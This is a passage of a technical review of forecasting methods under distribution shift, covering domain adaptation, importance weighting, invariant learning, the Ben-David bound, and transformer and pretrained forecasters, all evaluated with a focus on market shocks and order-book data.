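| Sales, from electricity | 1 day | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.277 |

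DAF's error is 7% to 16% lower than that of the same network trained on the target alone. The MMD and DANN versions share a recurrent network, so comparing them shows the effect of using a learned discriminator instead of a fixed formula. DANN did better on the two hourly targets and worse on the two daily ones.

The matching itself contributes little to DAF's gain. In a separate set of runs, removing the discriminator raised the error from 0.168 to 0.172 on traffic and from 0.119 to 0.121 on electricity. Making the two domains also share their values raised the errors more, to 0.176 and 0.127.

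*DATSING* (Hu, Tang and Bai, 2020) adapts a model to one series at a time. It starts with the deep network N-BEATS, pretrained on a broad collection of series. For each target series, it selects the most similar series in the collection, using a distance that allows for stretching in time, and trains the network further on them. Meanwhile, a discriminator learns to distinguish these similar series from randomly chosen ones. In the table, DATSING does about as well as training on the target alone. Jin and colleagues point out that it has no domain-specific features.

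None of these experiments used financial data. A market shock would also leave DAF without a target domain to train on. In *Weakly Guided Adaptation for Robust Time Series Forecasting*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) take their target domain from past data by labelling windows that contain public holidays. They pretrain on ordinary days, then train adversarially on equal numbers of ordinary and holiday windows. A trading version could use scheduled central bank announcements, but calendar labels would miss sudden events such as tariff rumours.

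### Importance weighting

Drawing equal numbers from two groups also changes how much each window counts. If 3% of windows contain a holiday, each of them enters training about 32 times as often as an ordinary window. Importance weighting chooses such factors from the distributions themselves. It multiplies the loss of each training window x by

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_train and p_test are the probabilities of meeting x in the training data and in the new data. With ℓ(x) as the model's average loss on input x,

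Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p_test(x) · ℓ(x)

The weighted training loss therefore equals the loss on the new data if ℓ(x) is the same in both datasets. This is true under covariate shift, the case in which Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied such weights in 2000. If P(y|x) has changed, the weighted loss estimates the wrong quantity.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 training windows come from stressed trading, and that after a shock half of all windows do. Reweighting gives each stressed window a weight of 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and each calm one about 0.5. The ten stressed windows then make up half of the total weight, and a standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 10,000 to about 40. If those ten windows come from the same minute, the model in effect learns stressed trading from a single example. Reweighting can't correct for the shift at all if the training data contain no stressed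 windows.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size more as the number of shifted inputs grows. When d independent, normally distributed inputs each shift by k standard deviations, the effective sample size shrinks to a fraction e^(−d·k²) of the original. A shift of half a standard deviation in one input leaves 78% of the sample, while the same shift in all 40 values of an order-book snapshot leaves about one part in 22,000. Real order-book values are correlated, so the exact figure would differ.

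The two probabilities are unknown, but a discriminator can estimate their ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of old and new windows and gives a window a probability c of being new, the estimated weight is c / (1 − c). A probability of 0.998 gives a weight of 499 and 0.999 gives 999, so an error of 0.001 in c can double the weight. Capping the weights prevents this, but the weighted loss then no longer equals the loss on the new data.

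The main comparisons of these methods in forecasting do not directly test importance weighting. *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) does test a related method, GroupDRO, which divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of the worst one. It needs no new data, because the training losses determine the weights. On daily exchange rates, GroupDRO changed a transformer's mean squared error only from 0.782 to 0.781. The groups were two to ten equal stretches of the training period, so a brief shock would have been grouped with a much larger amount of calm data.

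### Invariant learning

Reweighting lets a model use any relation that holds on average. Invariant learning tries to discard relations that hold only in some environments. Liu and colleagues give the example of flu forecasts, where they expect temperature changes to affect case numbers the same way in every season, whereas the share of flu among hospital records varies with the season.

Similarly, in the small-tick futures that Kurth and colleagues studied, book imbalance largely lost its relation to returns, but trade imbalance did not. A method trained on data from before and after 2011 could learn to rely more on trade imbalance, but the earlier data alone would give it no basis for doing so.

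One way to enforce invariance, called VREx, is to minimise

average loss over environments + λ · variance of the loss between environments

Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 in two environments, and a second has a loss of 0.55 in both. The first has the lower average loss, 0.5, but with λ = 1 its total is 0.59 and the second model's is 0.55, so minimizing the total selects the second model.

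This penalty can also count against a correct model, because the model's mean squared error quadruples when the noise doubles. Training can then reduce the gap by worsening forecasts for normal conditions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced IRM, which instead looks for features on which the same final layer is best in every environment.

These methods usually need someone to label the environments, and they assume that the inputs contain everything that systematically affects the outcome. Liu and colleagues designed FOIL for series that have no such labels and whose inputs leave out some of these influences. To find environments, FOIL trains several output layers on the same features and assigns each window to the layer that forecasts it best. It then takes a majority vote among neighbouring windows, so that an environment covers a stretch of time. On weekly flu data, the two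 environments it found corresponded mostly to winter and summer.

FOIL also assumes that unobserved influences, such as a new epidemic, only shift or rescale the outcome over the whole forecast horizon. It therefore standardises the actual path and the forecast path before comparing them. The resulting loss is 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between the two paths. FOIL adds an ordinary loss so that the model still learns the right level. In the example series, doubling the noise doubles the scale of the whole series, so standardisation removes the effect. Standardisation is undefined for a single value, so it does not suit order-book models that forecast one price change or one class.

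ShifTS, from *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 and comes partly from the same group. It addresses conditional shift directly. Its premise is that P(y|x) often looks unstable because the outcome also depends on what related series do during the forecast horizon. The method has four steps:

1. RevIN rescales the input window.
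2. During training, when the future is known, ShifTS joins the past and future of the related series and cuts them into overlapping slices. With 96 past and 96 future days, there are 97 slices. It learns a weight for each, drops those with below-average weights and adds up the rest.
3. The network learns to forecast this weighted sum from past data alone, and a small extra network turns the result into a correction to the main forecast.
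4. RevIN restores the original scale.

After training, ShifTS is a fixed function of the past window. If the same window is followed by a rise before a shock and by a fall after it, ShifTS makes the same forecast both times. It can help only if it has learned relations that still hold after the shock.

An order-book version could forecast order flow and convert it into a price change, since the two are closely related within the same interval. But order flow may be as hard to forecast as the price, and the conversion depends on price impact, which a shock can change.

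Both papers report tests on daily exchange rates, weekly flu data and hourly temperatures of electricity transformers, and ShifTS was also tested on more frequent transformer readings. The table gives mean squared errors for the exchange rates, which are the only market data. Informer and Crossformer are transformer neural networks. The Informer result for ShifTS comes from the ShifTS paper, where Informer without adaptation had an error of 0.839 instead of 0.782.

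| Method | Informer, 96 days ahead | Crossformer, average of 96 to 720 days |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.782 | 0.819 |
| GroupDRO | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| VREx | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| IRM | 0.716 | 0.846 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 0.475 |
| SAN | not tested | 0.415 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 0.497 |
| ShifTS | 0.137 | 0.470 |

Rescaling accounts for nearly all of the improvement. RevIN alone achieves 95% of FOIL's gain with Informer and does better than FOIL with Crossformer. ShifTS improves on RevIN by only 1% in the Crossformer tests, and SAN beats both. Replacing RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS lowers the error slightly further, to 0.407. FOIL's lead in the first column is uncertain, because ShifTS is only 0.001 behind and another table in the FOIL paper gives 0.142 for the same setting.

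ShifTS improves on RevIN by more on the other datasets. Its error was 18% lower on the flu data and 11% and 5% lower on the two hourly transformer datasets. The gains were larger where the related series shared more information with the target during the forecast horizon. The paper did not test it on traffic, electricity use or weather data because those series shift little. Neither paper compares its method with a forecast that repeats the last exchange rate.

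### Tests on unseen stocks and currencies

*Adaptive Latent Decomposition for Domain Generalization in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Xiao and de Rijke, 2026) tests forecasts on held-out domains, such as stocks or currencies, instead of later dates. The models were trained on about 80% of the domains in each dataset and tested on the rest. Five of the six datasets are daily, including the trading volume of 12 stocks and the exchange rates of eight countries. The sixth is hourly power use in three zones of a Moroccan city.

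Deng and colleagues' own method, adaptive latent decomposition (ALD), splits each window into a trend and a seasonal part. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, encodes each part and passes the codes to the forecaster. ALD also takes one training step on each test window before forecasting, using the end of the window in place of the unknown outcome. They assume covariate shift throughout.

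The next table uses DeepAR, a recurrent network, and the same error measure as the DAF experiment.

| Method | Stock volume, daily | Exchange rates, daily | Power use, hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last season | 0.257 | 0.019 | 0.482 |
| DeepAR | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.314 |
| DeepAR with DANN | 0.255 | 0.095 | 0.129 |
| DeepAR with GroupDRO | 0.248 | 0.075 | 0.134 |
| DeepAR with Cedar | 0.209 | 0.070 | 0.314 |
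| DeepAR with RevIN | 0.241 | 0.021 | 0.128 |
| DeepAR with ALD | 0.235 | 0.016 | 0.096 |

Deng and colleagues tested DANN with two networks on all six datasets. It raised the error in 9 of the 12 combinations, while RevIN lowered it in 9. DANN more than halved the error on power use but made the forecasts of both market series worse. On exchange rates, plain DeepAR had about four times the error of repeating earlier values, so a large improvement over DeepAR there is weak evidence that a method forecasts well.

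ALD did best on two of the three datasets in the table, but most of its gain on power use came from the test-time update. Without that step, its error was 0.294. On stock volume, ALD made DeepAR slightly worse and improved the two other networks. The best of the three ALD versions had an error of 0.201, while Chronos, a pretrained forecaster, had an error of 0.197 without any training on these data.

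Cedar penalises differences between training domains and accounts for how hard each domain is to forecast. Deng, Sprangers and colleagues reported in *Domain Generalization in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) that Cedar beat the base model on every dataset. In the 2026 tests with WaveNet, a convolutional network, Cedar raised the error on four of the six datasets. Three of those four were new in 2026, including web traffic, where the error rose from 0.139 to 0.334.

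### The Ben-David bound

The theoretical case for matching rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it before criticising how people use it. For a classifier h with two possible outcomes, and leaving out a term for finite samples,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + d + λ*

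The first two terms are the error rates on the target and the source. The term d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the chosen type, between how often the two disagree on the target and how often they disagree on the source. The last term, λ*, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the best single classifier for both domains.

The proof is short. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most d more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

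error_T(h) ≤ error_T(h*) + d + error_S(h) + error_S(h*)

The source and target errors of h* add up to λ*, which gives the bound. Ordinary training reduces error_S and matching reduces d, but neither controls λ*. Measuring λ* requires outcomes from the target.

A shock can change P(y|x) without changing the distribution of inputs. Suppose that the price moves towards the heavier side of the book 70% of the time in calm trading but only 30% of the time after the shock, while each imbalance occurs as often as before. The input distributions match, so d is 0. A classifier trained on calm data has an error of 0.3 before the shock and 0.7 after it. Whatever a classifier predicts for a given imbalance, its two error rates add up to 1, so λ* is 1. The bound is then 0.3 + 0 + 1 = 1.3, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Matching has no difference in inputs to remove, whereas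 a model retrained on outcomes from after the shock would return to an error of 0.3.

### Perfectly matched features with large errors

Matching can also create such a conflict where none existed. In a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 above −0.5 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 below 1.5 and 0 otherwise. A single rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere is correct throughout both domains.

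Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input matches the domains. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But a source feature of 0.75 has outcome 1, while a target feature of 0.75 comes from an input of 1.75 and has outcome 0. The same conflict occurs at every other value, so a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the entire target. Without matching, a threshold rule that predicts 1 for inputs above −0.5 would have been wrong on only half of the target.

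Subtracting each target input from 2 also spreads the target features evenly between 0 and 1, but the outcomes now agree with those of the source and the error is zero. The matching objective cannot distinguish this transformation from the previous one because both produce the same input distribution, but a few target outcomes could show which is right.

Matching works when the relation between the features that the classifier actually uses and the labels is stable across domains. Zhao and colleagues prove a second bound in which the distance between the two domains' labelling rules replaces λ*. Under covariate shift that distance is zero, so a small source error and similar input distributions are enough for a small target error. But a relation that is stable for the original inputs may not be stable for the matched features. In the counterexample, one rule fitted both domains before matching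 but not after. *Invariant Risk Minimization* describes another case, in which only the input distribution changes. Matching there gives a classifier worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source generalises well.

Perfectly matched features guarantee errors when the outcomes have different frequencies in the two domains, because they lead to the same mix of predictions in both. In the earlier example of a fixed label threshold, 68% of labels are flat in calm trading and 38% after volatility doubles. A classifier that predicts "flat" equally often in both must have error rates that add up to at least 30 percentage points, even if the input window shows the volatility clearly and P(y|x) has not changed. Zhao and colleagues' general lower bound on this sum is only about 3 points here, and they note that it is not always tight.

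They also trained DANN to recognise digits across three image collections with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose during the first few iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. Stopping early would have helped, but choosing when to stop requires target outcomes.

Matching is most promising when the domains differ in ways that are irrelevant to the outcome. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that high-dimensional inputs often contain such irrelevant information, and that removing it can bring the domains closer together. One example is a share's price level when a forecaster moves from one stock to another, although rescaling removes that more simply. Order-book depth after a shock does not qualify, because it affects how far the price will move.

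## Transformer forecasters and long input windows

A transformer with a long input window receives enough recent history to identify the current regime and can adjust its forecast accordingly. It uses the differences between calm and stressed data, whereas matching methods try to remove them from the network's internal representations. The transformer's parameters stay fixed during use, so any information about new conditions has to come from the window.

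### Self-attention

A transformer compares the time steps in its window through self-attention. For each step it computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the step's inputs by three learned matrices. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, write the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d_k + M) · V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all steps, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. M is a mask that some models use to stop a step from drawing on later ones.

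In a small example with three time steps, the query and key of each step are both its volatility, standardised over the window. The value is the size of the price move in ticks. d_k is 1, so the score of each step is its key times the query of step 3.

| Step | Volatility (query and key) | Move in ticks (value) | Score for step 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −1.41 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.10 |
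| 3 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The softmax raises e to each score, which gives 1.65, 0.37 and 1.65, and divides each result by the total of 3.67 to get weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The output for step 3 is 0.45 · 4 + 0.10 · 1 + 0.45 · 2 = 2.8 ticks. This is higher than the plain average of 2.3 because step 3 and the other volatile step get most of the weight, and the calm step gets little.

Step 1 would get the same attention score if it were 500 steps back. In a recurrent network, information from a distant step passes through every hidden-state update in between. If each update preserves 95%, only 0.6% is left after 99 updates. Gated networks such as the GRU can learn to preserve more, but they still pass the information along one step at a time.

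Attention links every pair of steps directly, which takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window length, from 10,000 for 100 steps to a million for 1,000. Many forecasters therefore group neighbouring values into patches. With patches of 32 values, a window of 512 becomes 16 patches and needs only 256 comparisons. Attention also ignores the order of the steps, so transformers add information about each step's position to the inputs.

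### What a long window reveals and what it mixes

In the example series, the persistence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. A forecaster can't estimate the persistence from the latest value alone, but it can from a window of values. An estimate of the persistence φ from n values has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n). With ten values, the error is 0.14 at a persistence of 0.9 and 0.27 at 0.5, which is too large to tell the two apart reliably. With 100 values, it is 0.04 and 0.09, so the difference is clear. A transformer trained on both regimes could use a window of that length to adjust its forecast.

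Right after a shock, however, a long window consists mostly of old data. If persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the window holds 100 values, an estimate from the whole window is still about 0.82 when 50 of the values are new, and about 0.62 when 90 are. The old values have a disproportionate effect because they vary more. DeepLOB's window of 100 snapshots contains only new data after about 19 seconds, but a window of 512 five-minute bars takes more than six trading days to refill, and one of 512 daily returns takes two years.

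In principle, attention can avoid this by giving the old steps little weight, but the matrices that determine which steps resemble each other come from training on the old regime. Suppose a shock hits between steps 2 and 3 of the small example and changes how volatility relates to price moves. Steps 1 and 3 have the same volatility reading, so they still get equal weight, although step 1 no longer helps much in predicting the next move. To give step 1 less weight, the network would need to have learned that the time of the shock matters more than the similarity in volatility.

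There is little direct evidence on how window length affects forecasts in fast markets. In *Volatility-Clustering Adaptation for Financial Time Series*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied the window of Kronos, a transformer pretrained on financial price bars, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on 15-minute cryptocurrency data. For forecasts 32 bars ahead, lengthening the window from 80 to 320 bars raised the rank correlation between forecast and actual price paths from 0.041 to 0.049, but also raised volatility forecast error by about a fifth. For forecasts 16 bars ahead, windows of 80 and 320 bars both did far worse than the default 160. Nearly every other change to the default settings also did far worse, so the cause looks more like unstable training than window length.

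### The Non-stationary Transformer

Rescaling each window by its own statistics removes a difference in level between old and new data, but it also removes information that attention could use. Liu, Wu and colleagues addressed this in 2022 in *Non-stationary Transformers*. They observed that after rescaling, a transformer produced very similar attention weights for quite different series. Their model rescales the window as RevIN does, without the learned scale and offset, and puts the lost information back into the attention formula:

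softmax((τ · Q′ · K′ᵀ + 1 · Δᵀ) / √d_k) · V′

Q′, K′ and V′ come from the rescaled window. The number τ restores the effect of the scale, and Δ, which has one entry per time step, restores the effect of the level. The 1 is a column of ones that adds Δ to every row.

The small example shows where the two terms come from. Let the raw volatility of step i be x_i = σ · x′_i + μ, where x′_i is the rescaled reading. With the raw readings as queries and keys, the score of step j for step i is

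x_i · x_j = σ² · x′_i · x′_j + μ · x_j + σ · μ · x′_i

The last term is the same for every j, and adding the same number to all scores in a row does not change the softmax. This leaves τ = σ² and Δ_j = μ · x_j. If σ is 2 and μ is 0, the scores in the table change from 0.5, −1 and 0.5 to 2, −4 and 2, and the weight of the calm step falls from 0.10 to 0.001. Attention is therefore much sharper on the raw data than on the rescaled data. This derivation holds only roughly in a real transformer, because the layers are not linear, so two small networks learn τ and Δ from the raw window and its statistics.

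Liu, Wu and colleagues reported that their changes cut mean squared error by 49% for a plain transformer and by 47% for both Informer and Reformer, on standard benchmarks including electricity use, weather and daily exchange rates. The baseline networks had no rescaling, so much of the gain may come from the rescaling.

The design also lacks RevIN's guarantee that forecasts shift and scale with the window, because τ and Δ depend on the raw level and scale. After a shock, the small networks have to compute τ and Δ from levels and scales that may not have appeared in training.

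### The challenge from linear models

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the leading transformers with linear models, including DLinear, which splits past values into trend and remainder and forecasts with a weighted sum. The linear models had lower errors across nine standard datasets, often by a wide margin. On daily exchange rates, even repeating the last value beat the transformers.

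"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" compared transformers with linear models on input windows of different lengths. With more history, the linear models' errors fell, but the transformers' errors mostly did not. On exchange rates, shuffling the values in the input window barely changed the transformers' errors, so they were making almost no use of the order of the values.

Part of the criticism does not apply to newer transformers. PatchTST, which reads patches of consecutive time steps and handles each variable separately, became more accurate with longer windows. *Fidel-TS*, a benchmark by Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026), compares it with DLinear on five hourly datasets and one five-minute dataset, covering solar and grid power, weather, road traffic and room sensors. PatchTST had the lower mean squared error in 16 of 24 combinations of dataset and horizon and tied in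 one. Its error was about 5% lower on average.

Another transformer, iTransformer, beat DLinear in 21 of the 24 combinations, by an average of about 8%. But iTransformer applies attention between variables and processes each variable's history with ordinary layers, so its lead is weak evidence that linking distant time steps improves forecasts. DLinear was the most accurate model on weather at the two longest horizons.

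By 2026, the claim that linear models generally beat transformers no longer holds, but the transformers' lead is modest and varies with the data. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. These results don't establish whether transformers beat linear models on order books, where TransLOB, TLOB and MBOFormer apply attention to much higher-frequency data.

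### Pretrained forecasters on daily stock returns

Most of the recent effort has gone into pretrained forecasters, which train on many series and forecast new ones from the input window alone. Three prominent families are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) list 120 million parameters for Chronos-2, 200 million for TimesFM 2.5 and 11 million for Moirai 2.0, all released between August and October 2025. Of these three, only Chronos-2 can use several related series at once, which an order-book forecaster would need.

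Rahimikia, Ni and Wang ran the largest test in finance, first published in November 2025. The figures here come from the revision a year later. The models forecast each US stock's next-day return, in excess of the risk-free rate, from its past 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns. The test covers 2001 to 2023 and about 18 million forecasts.

Rahimikia and colleagues tested Chronos and TimesFM as released, fine-tuned on US returns, and trained from scratch on US returns alone. They repeated both kinds of training every year, using only data up to that point. The main comparison was with CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, which they retrained on the same yearly schedule.

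They measured accuracy by an R² that compares a model with a forecast of zero:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared returns)

A model that always forecasts zero has an R² of 0, and a model with a negative R² has larger squared errors than that model. They also formed a portfolio every day by buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and selling short the tenth with the lowest. The table gives the portfolio's annual Sharpe ratio before trading costs.

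| Model | R², 5-day window | R², 512-day window | Correct direction, 512 days | Sharpe ratio, 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 51.2% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, as released | −46.86% | −1.37% | 51.0% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −17.02% | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −3.18% | −0.59% | 51.4% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM 2, as released | −27.96% | −2.80% | 49.8% | −0.18 |
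| TimesFM 2, fine-tuned | −529.52% | −146.79% | 50.0% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | −34.09% | −14.75% | 51.1% | 3.61 |

No model in the table, including CatBoost, beats a forecast of zero on squared error. Some models still have positive Sharpe ratios because a portfolio can profit if the forecasts rank the stocks correctly, even when the sizes of the forecasts are wrong.

The released models perform much better with long windows. With only five days of history, the portfolio based on Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, so its ranking was informative but inverted. Rahimikia and colleagues find this consistent with the model extrapolating recent returns in a market where daily returns tend to reverse. A longer window apparently lets the model detect that this series behaves differently from most of its training data.

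Fine-tuning reduced Chronos's squared error at the three shorter windows but destroyed most of its useful ranking at long ones. It made TimesFM 2's squared error much worse at every window. Models trained from scratch did better in the portfolio test, even though they were much smaller. The Chronos model trained from scratch had 46 million parameters, compared with 710 million in the released version. Adding foreign returns and company characteristics to the training data raised the Sharpe ratio of the TimesFM model trained from scratch to 7.62, above CatBoost's. Replacing the characteristics with randomly generated series brought comparable gains, so the variety of the training data seems to matter at least as much as its financial content.

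Other released models, including TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai, had mixed results. Toto, a model from the monitoring company Datadog, reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 with a 512-day window, but its R² was −111%. None of the released models did well across all windows and measures.

These portfolios trade every day, and costs consume most of the returns. Rahimikia and colleagues considered costs of up to 0.4%, and at that level every strategy in their cost tables lost money. The test years include the crises of 2008 and 2020, but the figures above are averages over all 23 years, so they do not show how the models performed in either crisis.

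### One-minute returns with a frozen model

Dewage, De Silva and Mondal (2026), in *Hybrid Neural-Classical Correction for Frozen Time Series Foundation Models*, tested TimesFM on higher-frequency data. The model forecast the 60 one-minute returns between 9:30 and 10:30 from the previous day's session and that morning's pre-market trading. The data cover ten technology stocks, two of them Alphabet share classes, from December 2024 to January 2026. The test set is the last 40 trading days, or the last 23 for Netflix.

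One method leaves TimesFM's parameters unchanged and trains separate modules to correct its forecasts. The best version combined a small neural network with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | RMSE, % | Average correlation within a day |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.195 | 0.044 |
| TimesFM, frozen | 0.195 | 0.059 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.174 | 0.352 |
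| TimesFM with neural correction | 0.171 | 0.215 |
| TimesFM with neural correction and random forest | 0.154 | 0.373 |

On its own, TimesFM was about as good as the historical mean. The corrections raised the correlation 6.4-fold, but Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that any improvement looks large when the starting point is near zero. The recurrent network, which reached 0.352 without the pretrained model, is a more informative comparison. None of the 12 variants keeps the corrections and removes TimesFM, so TimesFM may be contributing nothing.

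The corrected forecasts are also suspiciously good. The modules reduce RMSE from 0.195% to 0.154%, which means they explain over a third of the squared error for one-minute returns up to an hour ahead. In AdaRNN's daily stock test, the forecasts explained 1.3% of the variance. One possible reason is the overnight price jump. If the first return of the hour is measured from the previous day's close, it includes that jump, most of which trading before the opening has already revealed. The result comes from one random seed and a two-month test, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

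### When more fine-tuning data does not help

When a pretrained forecaster performs poorly, a natural response is to fine-tune it on as much data from the target market as possible. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with Kronos on 15-minute bars of 20 cryptocurrency pairs and daily bars of Chinese stocks in the CSI 300 and CSI 500 indices. They fine-tuned the model on all the training data, the oldest or latest 10%, and the oldest or latest 1%.

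The score averages the percentage change in the rank correlation of price paths and the percentage reduction in the error of volatility forecasts, both relative to the model before fine-tuning. A positive score means fine-tuning helped. The table gives scores for ordinary fine-tuning on forecasts 32 bars ahead. The last column shows which 1% slice had volatility closer to that of the test period.

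| Data | Oldest 1% | Latest 1% | All data | Closer in volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies, 15 minutes | −2.7 | +1.3 | −22.3 | Latest |
| CSI 300, daily | −0.5 | −10.2 | −11.8 | Oldest |
| CSI 500, daily | +0.8 | −6.0 | −3.3 | Oldest |

Fine-tuning on all the available data made the forecasts worse in all three markets. Fine-tuning only on the slice with similar volatility gave better forecasts each time, even when that slice was the oldest data available. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a long history mixes volatility regimes, many of them irrelevant to the period ahead.

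A simpler explanation for part of this is that a small slice changes the model less. On cryptocurrencies, the 1% slice moved the parameters less than a fifth as far as the full data did. The best scores in the table are close to zero, so these slices mostly avoided harm and added little skill. But the regime evidently matters too, because the oldest and latest slices are about equally small and still score differently. The percentages also exaggerate the harm on cryptocurrencies, where the rank correlation halved, but only from 0.051 to 0.025.

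At a horizon of 16 bars the pattern reversed. Training on small slices left the model well below its original accuracy, and only the full data restored it to roughly that level. Choosing data by volatility is therefore not a general substitute for having more data. In a live market the method also depends on the volatility regime lasting. Choosing by the volatility of the validation period before the test would have given the same slices, but that period would be a poor guide after a sudden shock.

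Nguyen and colleagues also propose a training objective that adds a penalty when the correlation between consecutive squared returns in the model's forecast paths differs from that in real data. This correlation reflects volatility clustering, in which large market moves tend to follow large moves. On cryptocurrencies, the new objective raised the average score over four horizons from −8.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to +3.9. On the two stock indices the scores were −0.9 and 0.0, so the model performed about as well as it had before fine-tuning.

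A path whose volatility keeps rising gets the same penalty as one whose volatility keeps falling, because reversing a sequence of returns leaves the correlation between neighbouring squared returns unchanged. This weakness matters after shocks. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to a small version of Chronos, some runs produced extremely volatile forecasts. In the worst setting, the volatility error was about 25,000 times that of the original model.

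*TimeRFT* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes a related problem to the usual fine-tuning objective. This objective rewards a model for matching the observed outcomes, including their noise, and so encourages it to memorise the training period. The paper instead proposes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several forecasts, is rewarded for the more accurate ones and is penalised for moving far from its pretrained state.

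### Sampling rates

Pretrained forecasters struggle in fast markets partly because they learned mainly from slower series. According to Dewage and colleagues, TimesFM's training data came from Google search trends, Wikipedia page views and synthetic series. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) lists temporal resolution and noise among the ways a target can differ from the pretraining data. It also notes that early transfer methods moved models between collections of series with the same sampling frequency.

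A window of 512 hourly values covers three weeks, or 21 daily cycles, which a pretrained model can recognise and continue. At the average event rate of the London stocks used for DeepLOB, 512 events cover 98 seconds, so the model has only short-term dependence to work from, and this changes with the sampling rate. If the example series, with a persistence of 0.9, is sampled at every tenth step, its persistence is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A model that has learned typical behaviour from slow series therefore has to use the window to infer a very different persistence.

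A model's number format can also erase small price changes. The original Chronos divides each value by the window's mean absolute value and sorts the result into about 4,000 bins between −15 and 15. For a share price near $100, each bin is roughly 73 cents wide, so a one-cent tick usually disappears. Feeding the model price changes instead of prices avoids this. Chronos-2 no longer uses such bins.

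### Test data in the pretraining set

Accuracy on old public datasets may overstate what a pretrained forecaster can do, because the test data may have been in its training set. Qiao and colleagues explain that such leakage is harder to detect in time series than in text, because a column of numbers has no recognisable meaning and the same data often circulate in different versions under different names. Leakage can even occur between separate periods, because neighbouring stretches of a series depend on each other.

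Related markets create a similar problem. A model trained on Treasury yields from March 2020 has an advantage when tested on Treasury futures from the same days, even though it has never seen the futures. Rahimikia and colleagues warn that the public models' pretraining data may overlap with their test years. If so, those models got weak results despite an unfair advantage. The models that the team trained from scratch do not have this problem.

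Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to prevent leakage by using data that earlier benchmarks had not used. Fidel-TS uses data from interfaces that require a login, and five of its six datasets run into 2025. The sixth, which contains room-sensor data, ends in 2020, so only the login requirement protects it from leakage. Xu and colleagues trained five models on each dataset and compared them with three pretrained forecasters, Chronos, Time-MoE and Sundial, which they used without further training.

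At the shortest horizon, the best pretrained model beat every trained one on two of the six datasets. At the longest horizon (a month for the hourly data and two days for the room sensors), its errors were 8% to 62% higher than the best trained model's across all six. Xu and colleagues conclude that pretrained forecasters did not show their claimed broad ability on new data. They did not test Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5.

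TIME, a benchmark by Qiao and colleagues, does include these newer models. It has 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks, and it divides each model's error by the error of a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle. Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex performed best of 12 pretrained models. New versions of Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai all beat their predecessors, which Qiao and colleagues take as evidence of real progress and not just better fits to familiar benchmarks. But TIME includes no models trained on the individual datasets, so it cannot show whether the newer versions have closed the gap that Fidel-TS found.

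About 17% of the series in TIME are non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties change over time. Most models beat the seasonal forecast by more on these series than on the rest, and TimesFM 2.5 overtook Chronos-2. But the seasonal forecast repeats an old cycle, which makes it a weak baseline when the level is moving. Repeating the last value would have been a harder test. Qiao and colleagues also found that the models often forecast an almost flat line on highly variable series, which can still score well.

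TIME offers little protection against leakage for markets, because its finance section consists of cryptocurrencies, US interest rates and oil prices, and such data have been public for years. These series are all daily, and even the fastest series in either benchmark have only one reading every five minutes.

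## A simulated market with shocks

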